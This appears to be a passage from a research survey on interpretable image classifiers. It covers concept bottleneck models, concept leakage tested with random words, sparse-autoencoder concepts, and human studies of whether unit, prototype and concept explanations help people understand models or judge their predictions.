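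The method recovered the correct paths more reliably than earlier methods on all three datasets tested. Its accuracy was comparable to theirs on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. With only a few ImageNet pictures per class, it was more accurate than every other interpretable method tested.

However, the class determines which paths count as correct, so recovering a path is partly the same task as naming the class. The concepts are also less descriptive than attributes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "polar bear minus bear" might mean white fur, but the method gives only a direction in CLIP's features.

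### Hidden information in the scores

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have yellow beaks, and a model gives "yellow beak" a score of 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the final layer can separate the species by checking whether the score is above 0.8.

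Joint training encourages leakage because the class loss rewards any score that helps identify the class. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested models with a single concept. The jointly trained model learned information about the class beyond whether the concept was present. The independent and sequential models did about as well as a classifier that knew the concept's true value, as they should.

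Leakage can be so extensive that the concepts hardly matter. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts of an ImageNet model with terms from Roman law and, in another test, with random strings of letters. The model still classified more than 85% of pictures correctly across 100 classes.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the backbone describes a picture by two features, a and b, and the scores for two irrelevant words happen to be

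pizza = a + 2b

lamp = 3a − b

The next layer can recover both features exactly:

a = (pizza + 2 × lamp) / 7

b = (3 × pizza − lamp) / 7

It can then classify the picture as if the concepts were not there. CLIP turns any text, even nonsense, into numbers, so random words can supply such mixtures.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. Let a linear classifier on d features have weights w, and let k concept scores be random weighted sums of those features. The average squared error in reproducing the original classifier's score from the concept scores is at most

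v · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

where v is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The limit falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. The label-free model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a random set of the same size could reproduce the ordinary classifier exactly if the final layer could use all of it. High accuracy with thousands of concepts is therefore no evidence that their names mean anything.

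### Accuracy with five concepts

To limit leakage, Srivastava and colleagues compare models that use equally few concepts per class. Their measure is the number of effective concepts:

NEC = non-zero weights in the final layer / number of classes

With an NEC of five, each class depends on five concepts on average, few enough for a person to check. The table gives accuracy at this level and average accuracy over six levels from 5 to 30. The random model uses an untrained concept layer.

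| Concepts | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% | 73.4% |
| Label-free | 60.3% | 67.9% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 73.2% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

On ImageNet, the random model is only six points behind the label-free one on average, but 19 points behind at five concepts, so limiting the number of concepts makes their meaning matter more. The limit works badly on birds, where random concepts beat the label-free ones. This is probably because the backbone had already learned the 200 species, so even random mixtures of its features separated them well. With a CLIP backbone, random concepts were only 25.4% accurate on birds at the same limit.

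Showing a user only the five largest weights of a model that uses many more does not fully explain its decisions. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the top five weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's decisions changed, as did 81% of those made by *Language in a Bottle*'s model. For VLG-CBM, which they had trained with five, the figure was 0.12%.

VLG-CBM seems to lose only about three points of accuracy on ImageNet compared with the ordinary ResNet-50, but its concept labels are flawed. It labels the training pictures with an object detector and, to save computation, checks for each concept only in pictures of the classes that GPT-3 linked to it. If "orange beak" is only on the puffin's list, the detector never checks other birds for orange beaks, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning to recognise puffins.

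De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, exposed this leakage by replacing the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision. When the detector looked for every concept in every picture, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random concepts. Fixing the number of concepts per decision therefore does not rule out leakage, and researchers also need to run the random-word test at the same number.

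### Concepts taken from the network itself

De Santis and colleagues start from the features the backbone has already learned. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites those features as a list in which only a few entries are active for any picture. GPT-4.1, a model that handles pictures and text, names an entry by comparing pictures that activate it with pictures that do not. It then labels the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 pictures. The concept layer learns from these labels because the name is only a guess about what the entry does.

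They also measure sparsity differently. NEC counts weights, so it permits only a small vocabulary when there are few classes. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class's score, averaged over pictures and classes. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three cover 96% of the total, so the count is three even though five weights are in use.

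| Pictures | Ordinary | De Santis and colleagues, NCC 5 | Label-free, NCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% |
| Skin lesions (average over classes) | 75.4% | 70.1% | 64.3% |

The loss of three to five points comes from limiting explanations to about five concepts. Allowing more concepts recovers some of that accuracy. ImageNet accuracy averaged 73.6% across six levels from 5 to 30 concepts. On birds, classifiers using real concepts were more accurate than those using random words when three to five concepts contributed to a decision, but the two were similarly accurate from about ten concepts onwards. Even at the lowest levels, classifiers using random words did far better than guessing, so some leakage remains.

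GPT-4.1's marks are another weakness. On birds, they agreed with the human labels only 69% of the time, though the human labels are themselves unreliable. Showing GPT-4.1 one picture at a time instead of 25 raised agreement to 74%, but doing this for ImageNet would have raised the cost from about $370 to $9,250.

### How accuracy falls as concepts are removed

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) describes a model that gives each concept a cone in a curved space, with wide cones for general concepts such as "animal" and narrow ones for specific concepts. A concept is active when the picture's features lie inside its cone. On ImageNet, the model is 58.1% accurate with all 2,950 concepts available, compared with 65.4% for a linear classifier on the same features.

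Accuracy barely changes at first as the number of concepts allowed is reduced, and is 56.8% at 100 concepts. It then falls faster, to 52.3% at 50 concepts, 44.2% at 20 and 34.6% at 10, and drops by almost half to 17.9% at 5.

A label-free model built on a CLIP network trained on 20 times as much data starts higher, at 73.8% with no limit on concepts, but drops to 54.0% when limited to 100. It is still at 51.8% with 20 concepts, but falls to 17.4% with five. Its score without a limit is therefore a very poor guide to how well it can classify with an explanation that a person could read.

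The curve is much flatter for De Santis and colleagues, whose model is more accurate with five contributing concepts than Uyterlinde and colleagues' model is with thousands. The two studies use different backbones and count concepts differently, but the source of the concepts probably matters too. Uyterlinde and colleagues compare pictures with written descriptions and do not train concept detectors, while De Santis and colleagues choose concepts that the backbone already uses to separate the classes. A flat curve can also be a sign of leakage, as it was for VLG-CBM.

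Some researchers limit the whole vocabulary instead of the number of concepts per class. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy across two CIFAR datasets and a bird dataset barely rose beyond 300 concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects concepts in rounds and matches an opaque network on most of six small datasets. On three of them, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of its full accuracy. All these datasets have far fewer classes than ImageNet, so such small vocabularies may not be enough there.

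### What the bird attributes can explain

CUB has human labels for each attribute, so researchers can check how well the attributes alone identify the species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave several classifiers only the 112 attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier was 37.5% accurate. That figure is not a strict ceiling, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and yes-or-no labels omit degrees of colour or shape that a picture can show. But it is far below the 76% to 80% that Koh and colleagues' models reached.

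Part of the difference comes from the majority vote, which gives every photograph of a species the same attributes, including those of legs hidden behind a branch. These labels match the annotators' records for individual photographs only 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' models predicted 97% of the majority labels correctly. A model could hardly do this by looking only for visible attributes, but it could by recognising the species and then predicting its typical attributes.

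To find where the extra information enters, Saralajew and colleagues trained concept layers on several backbones and then fitted a linear classifier to the concept scores alone. With ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, the classifier reached 72% accuracy. With BagNet backbones, which use only small patches, it reached 43% for patches 33 pixels wide, 32% for 17 pixels and 16% for 9 pixels. Most of the species information in ResNet-50's scores therefore came from outside the patch that would show the attribute. The smallest patches also made the attributes hard to recognise, so some of the fall in accuracy was not caused by leakage.

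As expected, joint training raised the accuracy of the 33-pixel version from 43% to 55% but lowered its attribute accuracy from 90% to 71%.

Even in the 33-pixel model, the strongest response was not always near the relevant part of the bird. It was near the head 80% of the time when the model predicted a head attribute, but near the body only 18% of the time when it predicted a body attribute. The model had learned to identify the species from the head and infer the bird's other attributes from the species. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised the figure for the body to 46%, but reduced species accuracy to 25%.

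### Fixes and their costs

One way to remove the hidden information is to round every concept score to yes or no. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) says this prevents leakage but lowers accuracy. Rounding removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 in the earlier example, but it cannot help if the pattern of yeses and noes already identifies the species. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of a joint model trained on majority labels, accuracy based on those scores hardly changed, going from 69.0% to 68.5%. With labels for individual photographs, it fell from 57% to 52%.

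Tapli and colleagues changed the concept layer instead. Many recent models compute both the concept scores and the classes by weighted sums, and two weighted sums in a row can be equivalent to a single one. They added a step between the two that sets negative values to zero, so the second sum can no longer simply undo the first. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, replacing relevant concepts with random words had made almost no difference before this change, but lowered accuracy by about 25 points after it.

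With a ResNet-50 backbone, this model was 82.3% accurate, nine points below an ordinary linear classifier. Training it to imitate the ordinary classifier's outputs raised accuracy to 85.5%. Using random words as the concepts lowered accuracy by 25 points, but it was still about 60%, where guessing would give 1%, so the model is only a partial fix. Tapli and colleagues warn that imitation might bring class information back into the concept scores.

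Another approach is to give the classifier an explicit second path that carries the extra information around the concepts, like the residual in the Standard Interpretable Model. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a concept then has a less predictable effect, because the second path may carry evidence about the same concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when a list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction. Saralajew and colleagues, who cite this argument, agree that not all leakage is harmful, but want researchers to find out where a model's accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts for it.

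Their test of concept embedding models shows why. These models give each concept a list of numbers as well as the single score that a user sees, and the final layer uses the lists. With majority labels, such a model was 76.9% accurate on birds, compared with 69.7% for a linear classifier that had only the visible scores. When the researchers blurred the part of the bird that an attribute describes, the attribute's score fell by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, with almost no reason for the change visible in the scores.

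## Studies with people: are the resulting models easier to understand?

Benchmark accuracy does not measure whether people understand a classifier, so some researchers have tested this with people, with mixed results. In the one experiment that compared a network before and after training on human similarity judgements, people found its features much easier to locate afterwards, but its accuracy fell by seven points. Explanations from models that are interpretable by design often persuade people that a wrong prediction is right. Showing people named concepts has helped them make better decisions, but not clearly more than showing them only the model's answer.

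### Guessing what activates a unit

Each unit in a network responds strongly to some pictures and weakly to others. A person who has understood a unit from examples should be able to predict its response to a new picture. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks in this way. (This is Roland Zimmermann, not the Zimmermann who worked on DINO-QPM.)

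Participants saw nine pictures that activate a unit most and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new pictures activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them judged each unit.

When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret, and neither were those whose decisions agreed more with people's. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. When the examples were artificial pictures, generated by a program to activate the unit strongly, the more accurate networks were harder to interpret.

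With the artificial pictures, people did significantly better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one, perhaps because the adversarially trained network's pictures contain fewer of the noise-like patterns that also clutter ordinary gradient maps. Photographs still helped much more than artificial pictures, even for the adversarially trained network.

A score of 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures came from opposite extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme pictures, from around the 99th percentile, scores dropped sharply, and with artificial examples they were close to chance. People could recognise a unit's most extreme responses but could say little about how it usually behaved.

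### A shortcut in the test

People can also choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what a unit responds to. If the pictures that activate the unit least all show corn, and one of the two new pictures also shows corn, the other must be the right answer.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps. They repeated the test on two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

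In the original experiment, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. Another way to correct for the shortcut is to divide each model's gain over its baseline by the largest gain it could have made. ResNet-50 gained 57.5% of a possible 40 points, and ViT-B/32 gained 56.9% of a possible 46.4. By this measure the two are practically equal, so the test can't show which is easier to interpret.

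### Scoring hundreds of networks without people

Testing people is too expensive for a large survey. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers trained on human judgements. For each new picture q, their program calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongest examples − average similarity to the weakest examples

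and favours the picture with the higher Δ. For example, one picture might have average similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the other 0.4 and 0.5. Their Δ values are 0.3 and −0.1, so the program favours the first. A unit's score is the average probability that the program gives to the right answer over 20 such choices.

These scores correlated closely with the human results (0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units). They also predicted how 236 new participants would respond to units from two networks. The participants found the highest-scoring units easy and the lowest-scoring units hard.

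The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to be less interpretable, with a correlation of about −0.5. Similarly, when a single ResNet-50 was trained, its interpretability rose during the first pass through the pictures, then declined as accuracy continued to improve. This may be because the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

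This is the largest body of evidence that accuracy and interpretability conflict in ordinary networks. However, the automatic score copies the two-picture test, including the comparison with the weakest examples. If elimination works less well for more accurate networks, that could explain part of the correlation. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses other automatic measures, also checked against human judgements, and reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable, which is nearly the opposite result. Vision transformers also tended to score low.

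### Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

All these tests measure how well people understand single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, point out that one unit may respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns. People may then fail to understand the unit even if the network as a whole represents each pattern clearly.

Suppose wheels activate two units equally, eyes activate only the first, and grass activates only the second. Wheels, eyes and grass then correspond to the directions (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither unit has a single meaning. If both units have an activation of 2, the picture could contain either wheels or both eyes and grass.

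A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of such directions and describes each set of activations with only a few of them:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_n d_n, with at most K of the strengths a_j different from zero

Here x is the list of activations and each d_j is a learned direction, which researchers call a feature. With K = 1, the autoencoder would describe (2, 2) as wheels with strength 2. Training adjusts the directions so that these short descriptions reproduce the original activations as closely as possible.

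In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of six vision transformers. For most of the networks, the autoencoder described the 768 activations at each image position using at most 38 of its 7,680 features. These descriptions captured 71% to 90% of the variation in the activations, so the tests with people leave out part of what each network computes.

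### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Two of the six networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on ImageNet labels. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which are trained on large datasets without class labels so that they can be used for many tasks.

To compare similar features across networks, Colin and colleagues used the same 559 pictures for every network and selected the three features that contributed most to that network's answer for each picture. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, heat maps of where it responds, and an artificial picture. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words, so they could not answer by ruling out a wrong option.

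The clicking score compares the chosen position with the rest of the picture's heat map. If p is the share of pixels no hotter than the one clicked, and m is the same share for a pixel of average heat, a click on an above-average pixel scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m)

With m = 0.70 and p = 0.94, the score is 0.9, or 90 out of 100. A click on a pixel of average heat scores 50, whether the feature responds in one small spot or across half the picture. One measure of the descriptions is how similar they are when different people describe the same feature. Another uses CLIP to rate how well a description fits the parts of the photographs where the feature responds.

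*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports the same clicking scores, based on 228 participants. The two tasks together had 377 participants. The table's figures for accuracy and for agreement with people on THINGS triplets also come from this abstract.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Clicking score | Similarity of descriptions | Agreement on THINGS |
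|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.2% | 80.3 | 0.493 | 47.5% |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 86.0 | 0.519 | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 71.0 | 0.433 | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 79.6 | 0.458 | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 78.2% | 79.7 | 0.440 | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 80.0% | 71.4 | 0.443 | 40.8% |

On both tasks, all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. The comparison may favour ViT-B and ViT-S, because the researchers chose features that matter for naming ImageNet classes, which these two networks had learned to do.

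Some of the gap also depends on how the researchers computed the heat maps. When they rescored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP still had the two lowest scores.

### How much can six networks show?

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of performance, but their data don't rule out a strong trade-off. Across six networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.93 to 0.54. With so few networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant.

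Two properties did correlate significantly with the clicking score. One was agreement with people about broad similarity on THINGS (0.84). The other was locality (0.91), or how far a feature's heat is concentrated in a small part of the picture. For a heat map with n pixels and values x_i, locality is

H = (√n − Σ|x_i| / √(Σx_i²)) / (√n − 1)

In a map of four pixels, locality is 1 if all the heat is in one pixel, 0.59 if two pixels share it equally, and 0 if all four do. When a feature is concentrated, people can look for something definite, such as a beak, instead of having to guess what a large area has in common.

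How much a model relied on the same regions as people was almost uncorrelated with its clicking score (0.14). Its agreement with people about finer similarities wasn't significantly correlated with the score either (−0.41 on NIGHTS and 0.20 on the fine triplets from Levels).

The result for broad similarity is less certain than it looks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports correlations of −0.48 for accuracy and 0.84 for THINGS, and describes them as rank correlations, which use only the order of the networks. But the published scores produce those figures only as ordinary correlations, which use the scores themselves. The rank correlations are about −0.75 and 0.77, and neither is significant with six networks. By rank, the evidence that accurate networks are harder to understand is about as strong as the evidence that networks with human-like broad similarities are easier to understand.

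Colin and colleagues also compared nine properties of the networks with three measures of interpretability. With 27 tests, one or two significant results could easily arise by chance. Locality has better support because it correlated with all three measures, in one case at 0.99. Scoring the descriptions with small crops around the hottest point may have favoured local features, but scoring with whole pictures gave similar results. Still, networks with more local features may be easier to understand for some other reason, and six networks are too few to separate the possible causes.

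### The same network before and after alignment

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, tested directly whether changing a network's human alignment helps people understand it. They compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on the NIGHTS judgements, and also included DINOv3 without such training. The clicking task was done by 119 people, with 1,677 trials for each network.

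| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement on NIGHTS | Clicking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 71.2 |
| DINOv2 trained on NIGHTS | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.8 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1 |

The aligned network was significantly more interpretable than either of the others. This is the best evidence so far that a perceptual prior can make a network easier to understand, because the two versions of DINOv2 have the same architecture and starting weights. The seven-point loss of accuracy is consistent with the losses that Sundaram and colleagues found on most classification tasks after training on NIGHTS.

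The gain is surprising because agreement on NIGHTS did not predict interpretability across the six networks. However, those networks differed by only about four points on NIGHTS, which may be too little to show an effect. Alternatively, the training may have helped by making features more local. Colin, Oliver and Serre noticed that the aligned features responded in smaller areas and seemed to rely less on the wider scene, though they judged this by eye and did not measure it. More local features could be easier to find, but they could also lose context that helps with classification.

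The ordinary ViT-B from the six-network comparison, which was trained on labels alone, had an accuracy of 78.9% and a clicking score of 86.0. Alignment only brought DINOv2 to about the same level on these two measures.

The experiment also lacked a control, such as Muttenthaler and colleagues' test with wrong answers, to check whether the human judgements themselves made the features simpler. Further training on any set of triplets might have had the same effect. The aligned features also looked less visually rich, so they may be easier to locate but reveal less about a decision. A description task could have tested this, but the experiment only asked participants to click.

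The loss of accuracy may be specific to NIGHTS. AligNet, which uses broader judgements, mostly avoided such losses. If the correlation with broad similarity is causal, AligNet's networks should also be easier to understand. This experiment did not include them or networks trained with the harmonizer.

### Can people spot mistakes from an explanation?

A person may understand a network's features and still be unable to tell when it has made a mistake. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people recognize such mistakes, in 19 studies of four methods with 50 people each. GradCAM draws a heat map for a network that has already been trained, while BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are interpretable by design. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

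In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers removed the species names so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The table shows how often participants believed the prediction.

| Method | Prediction was right | Prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
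| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They told right predictions from wrong ones best with ProtoPNet's explanations, but not well enough for the explanations to be useful for this purpose. With ProtoPNet, people correctly judged 73.2% of the right predictions and 46.4% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if a model were right 80% of the time, they would correctly judge about 68% of its predictions (0.8 × 73.2% + 0.2 × 46.4%). Someone who ignored the explanations and accepted every prediction would be correct about 80% of the time.

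In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the model's prediction was right, people picked the correct class 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When it was wrong, they picked the correct class 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The comparison between methods is rough because each needed its own network and display, but when predictions were right, the three designs meant to be interpretable did worse than GradCAM, whose heat map is added after training.

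BagNet shows that a faithful explanation can still be hard to use. It always predicts the class with the most evidence, so participants only had to find the heat map with the most red to identify its prediction. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes looked too similar to tell apart by eye, although the small differences between them determined the prediction.

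Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as driving. Most of the losses in the matched benchmark comparisons are smaller than either figure, so people may well accept them. But these participants placed a high value on explanations that had hardly helped them find mistakes.

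### Do people see the similarity between prototypes?

A prototype explains a decision only if people can see why the network scores two patches as similar. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of the matched patches. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's own similarity scores (0.06) and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of these tests because people differ greatly when they numerically rate a vague quality such as similarity. HIVE also hid the networks' similarity scores and showed the prototypes of each class separately, although many of these networks do not reach decisions that way.

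ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps to classify a bird, which overwhelmed participants in pilot studies. Kim and colleagues therefore simplified the task with four classes by asking people to make only the last two decisions. Participants understood how decision trees work, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple one.

Newer prototypes may be easier to recognise. *Tell me why* (2025) describes a classifier built on a foundation model and a user study of what its prototypes have in common. On average, 86% of a prototype's examples fitted a single category, such as a bird's breast. One prototype responded to writing in the picture, such as a signature, which could be a misleading clue in the dataset. A developer could use this to correct the classifier. Neither this study nor the 30-person study of part-based facial expression recognition tested whether seeing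 the prototypes helps people judge individual predictions.

*EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to networks that are already trained, comes closer to such a test. Participants saw explanations for a network's top two classes and had to say which one it had predicted. They did better than chance, so the explanations contain some information about the decision. But a person who can identify the network's prediction may still not know whether it is correct.

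### Concepts that users can correct

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing and correcting a bottleneck model's concepts leads to better decisions. It reports two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

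Every participant classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Some people had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its concepts, and some could change the concepts. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

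People who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. Those who saw concepts were only two or three points more accurate than the model alone.

The concepts helped people reject the model's wrong answers in the email experiment, but not clearly in the sparrow experiment. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, versus 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. For sparrows, the overall results imply that people with fixed concepts were right on only about half of the pictures the model got wrong, no better than people who saw the answer alone. Most of the benefit with sparrows came from people accepting the model's correct answers more often.

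People used the corrections sensibly. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest classified sparrows with 86% accuracy, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. They chose to use the feature, so they may have been more careful. However, Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out inactive participants made no difference in the email experiment.

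The sparrow experiment was a favourable case. The researchers selected photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, whereas the usual CUB labels can include features that the photograph doesn't show. With 200 species and over a hundred attributes, people would have far more to check, although they would know less about the birds and might need more help.

The effects on confidence and trust were small. In the sparrow experiment, people who could change the concepts were more confident than people with no help, but confidence did not differ in the email experiment. Overall trust in the model did not differ between the kinds of help. People who actually changed concepts agreed slightly less than those who saw only the answer that the system could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes.

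*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) adds to the concern about excessive trust. It measures trust by how often people give the same answer as the model. Experts who could see concepts but not change them agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who could change concepts agreed with its initial answers 66% of the time and were more accurate overall. Their agreement rose by almost 13% after they made corrections, but we would expect some increase because they had helped produce the new answers.

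In the same work, lay people who could change concepts also agreed with the model more often afterwards, but their accuracy improved only if they were using the less accurate of two models. Bogani and colleagues note that the lay study had only 13 people in each group and used the card game blackjack, and that the expert study had no group that saw only the model's answer. The expert study therefore cannot show how much of the experts' excessive agreement came from the concepts and how much came from seeing any answer at all.
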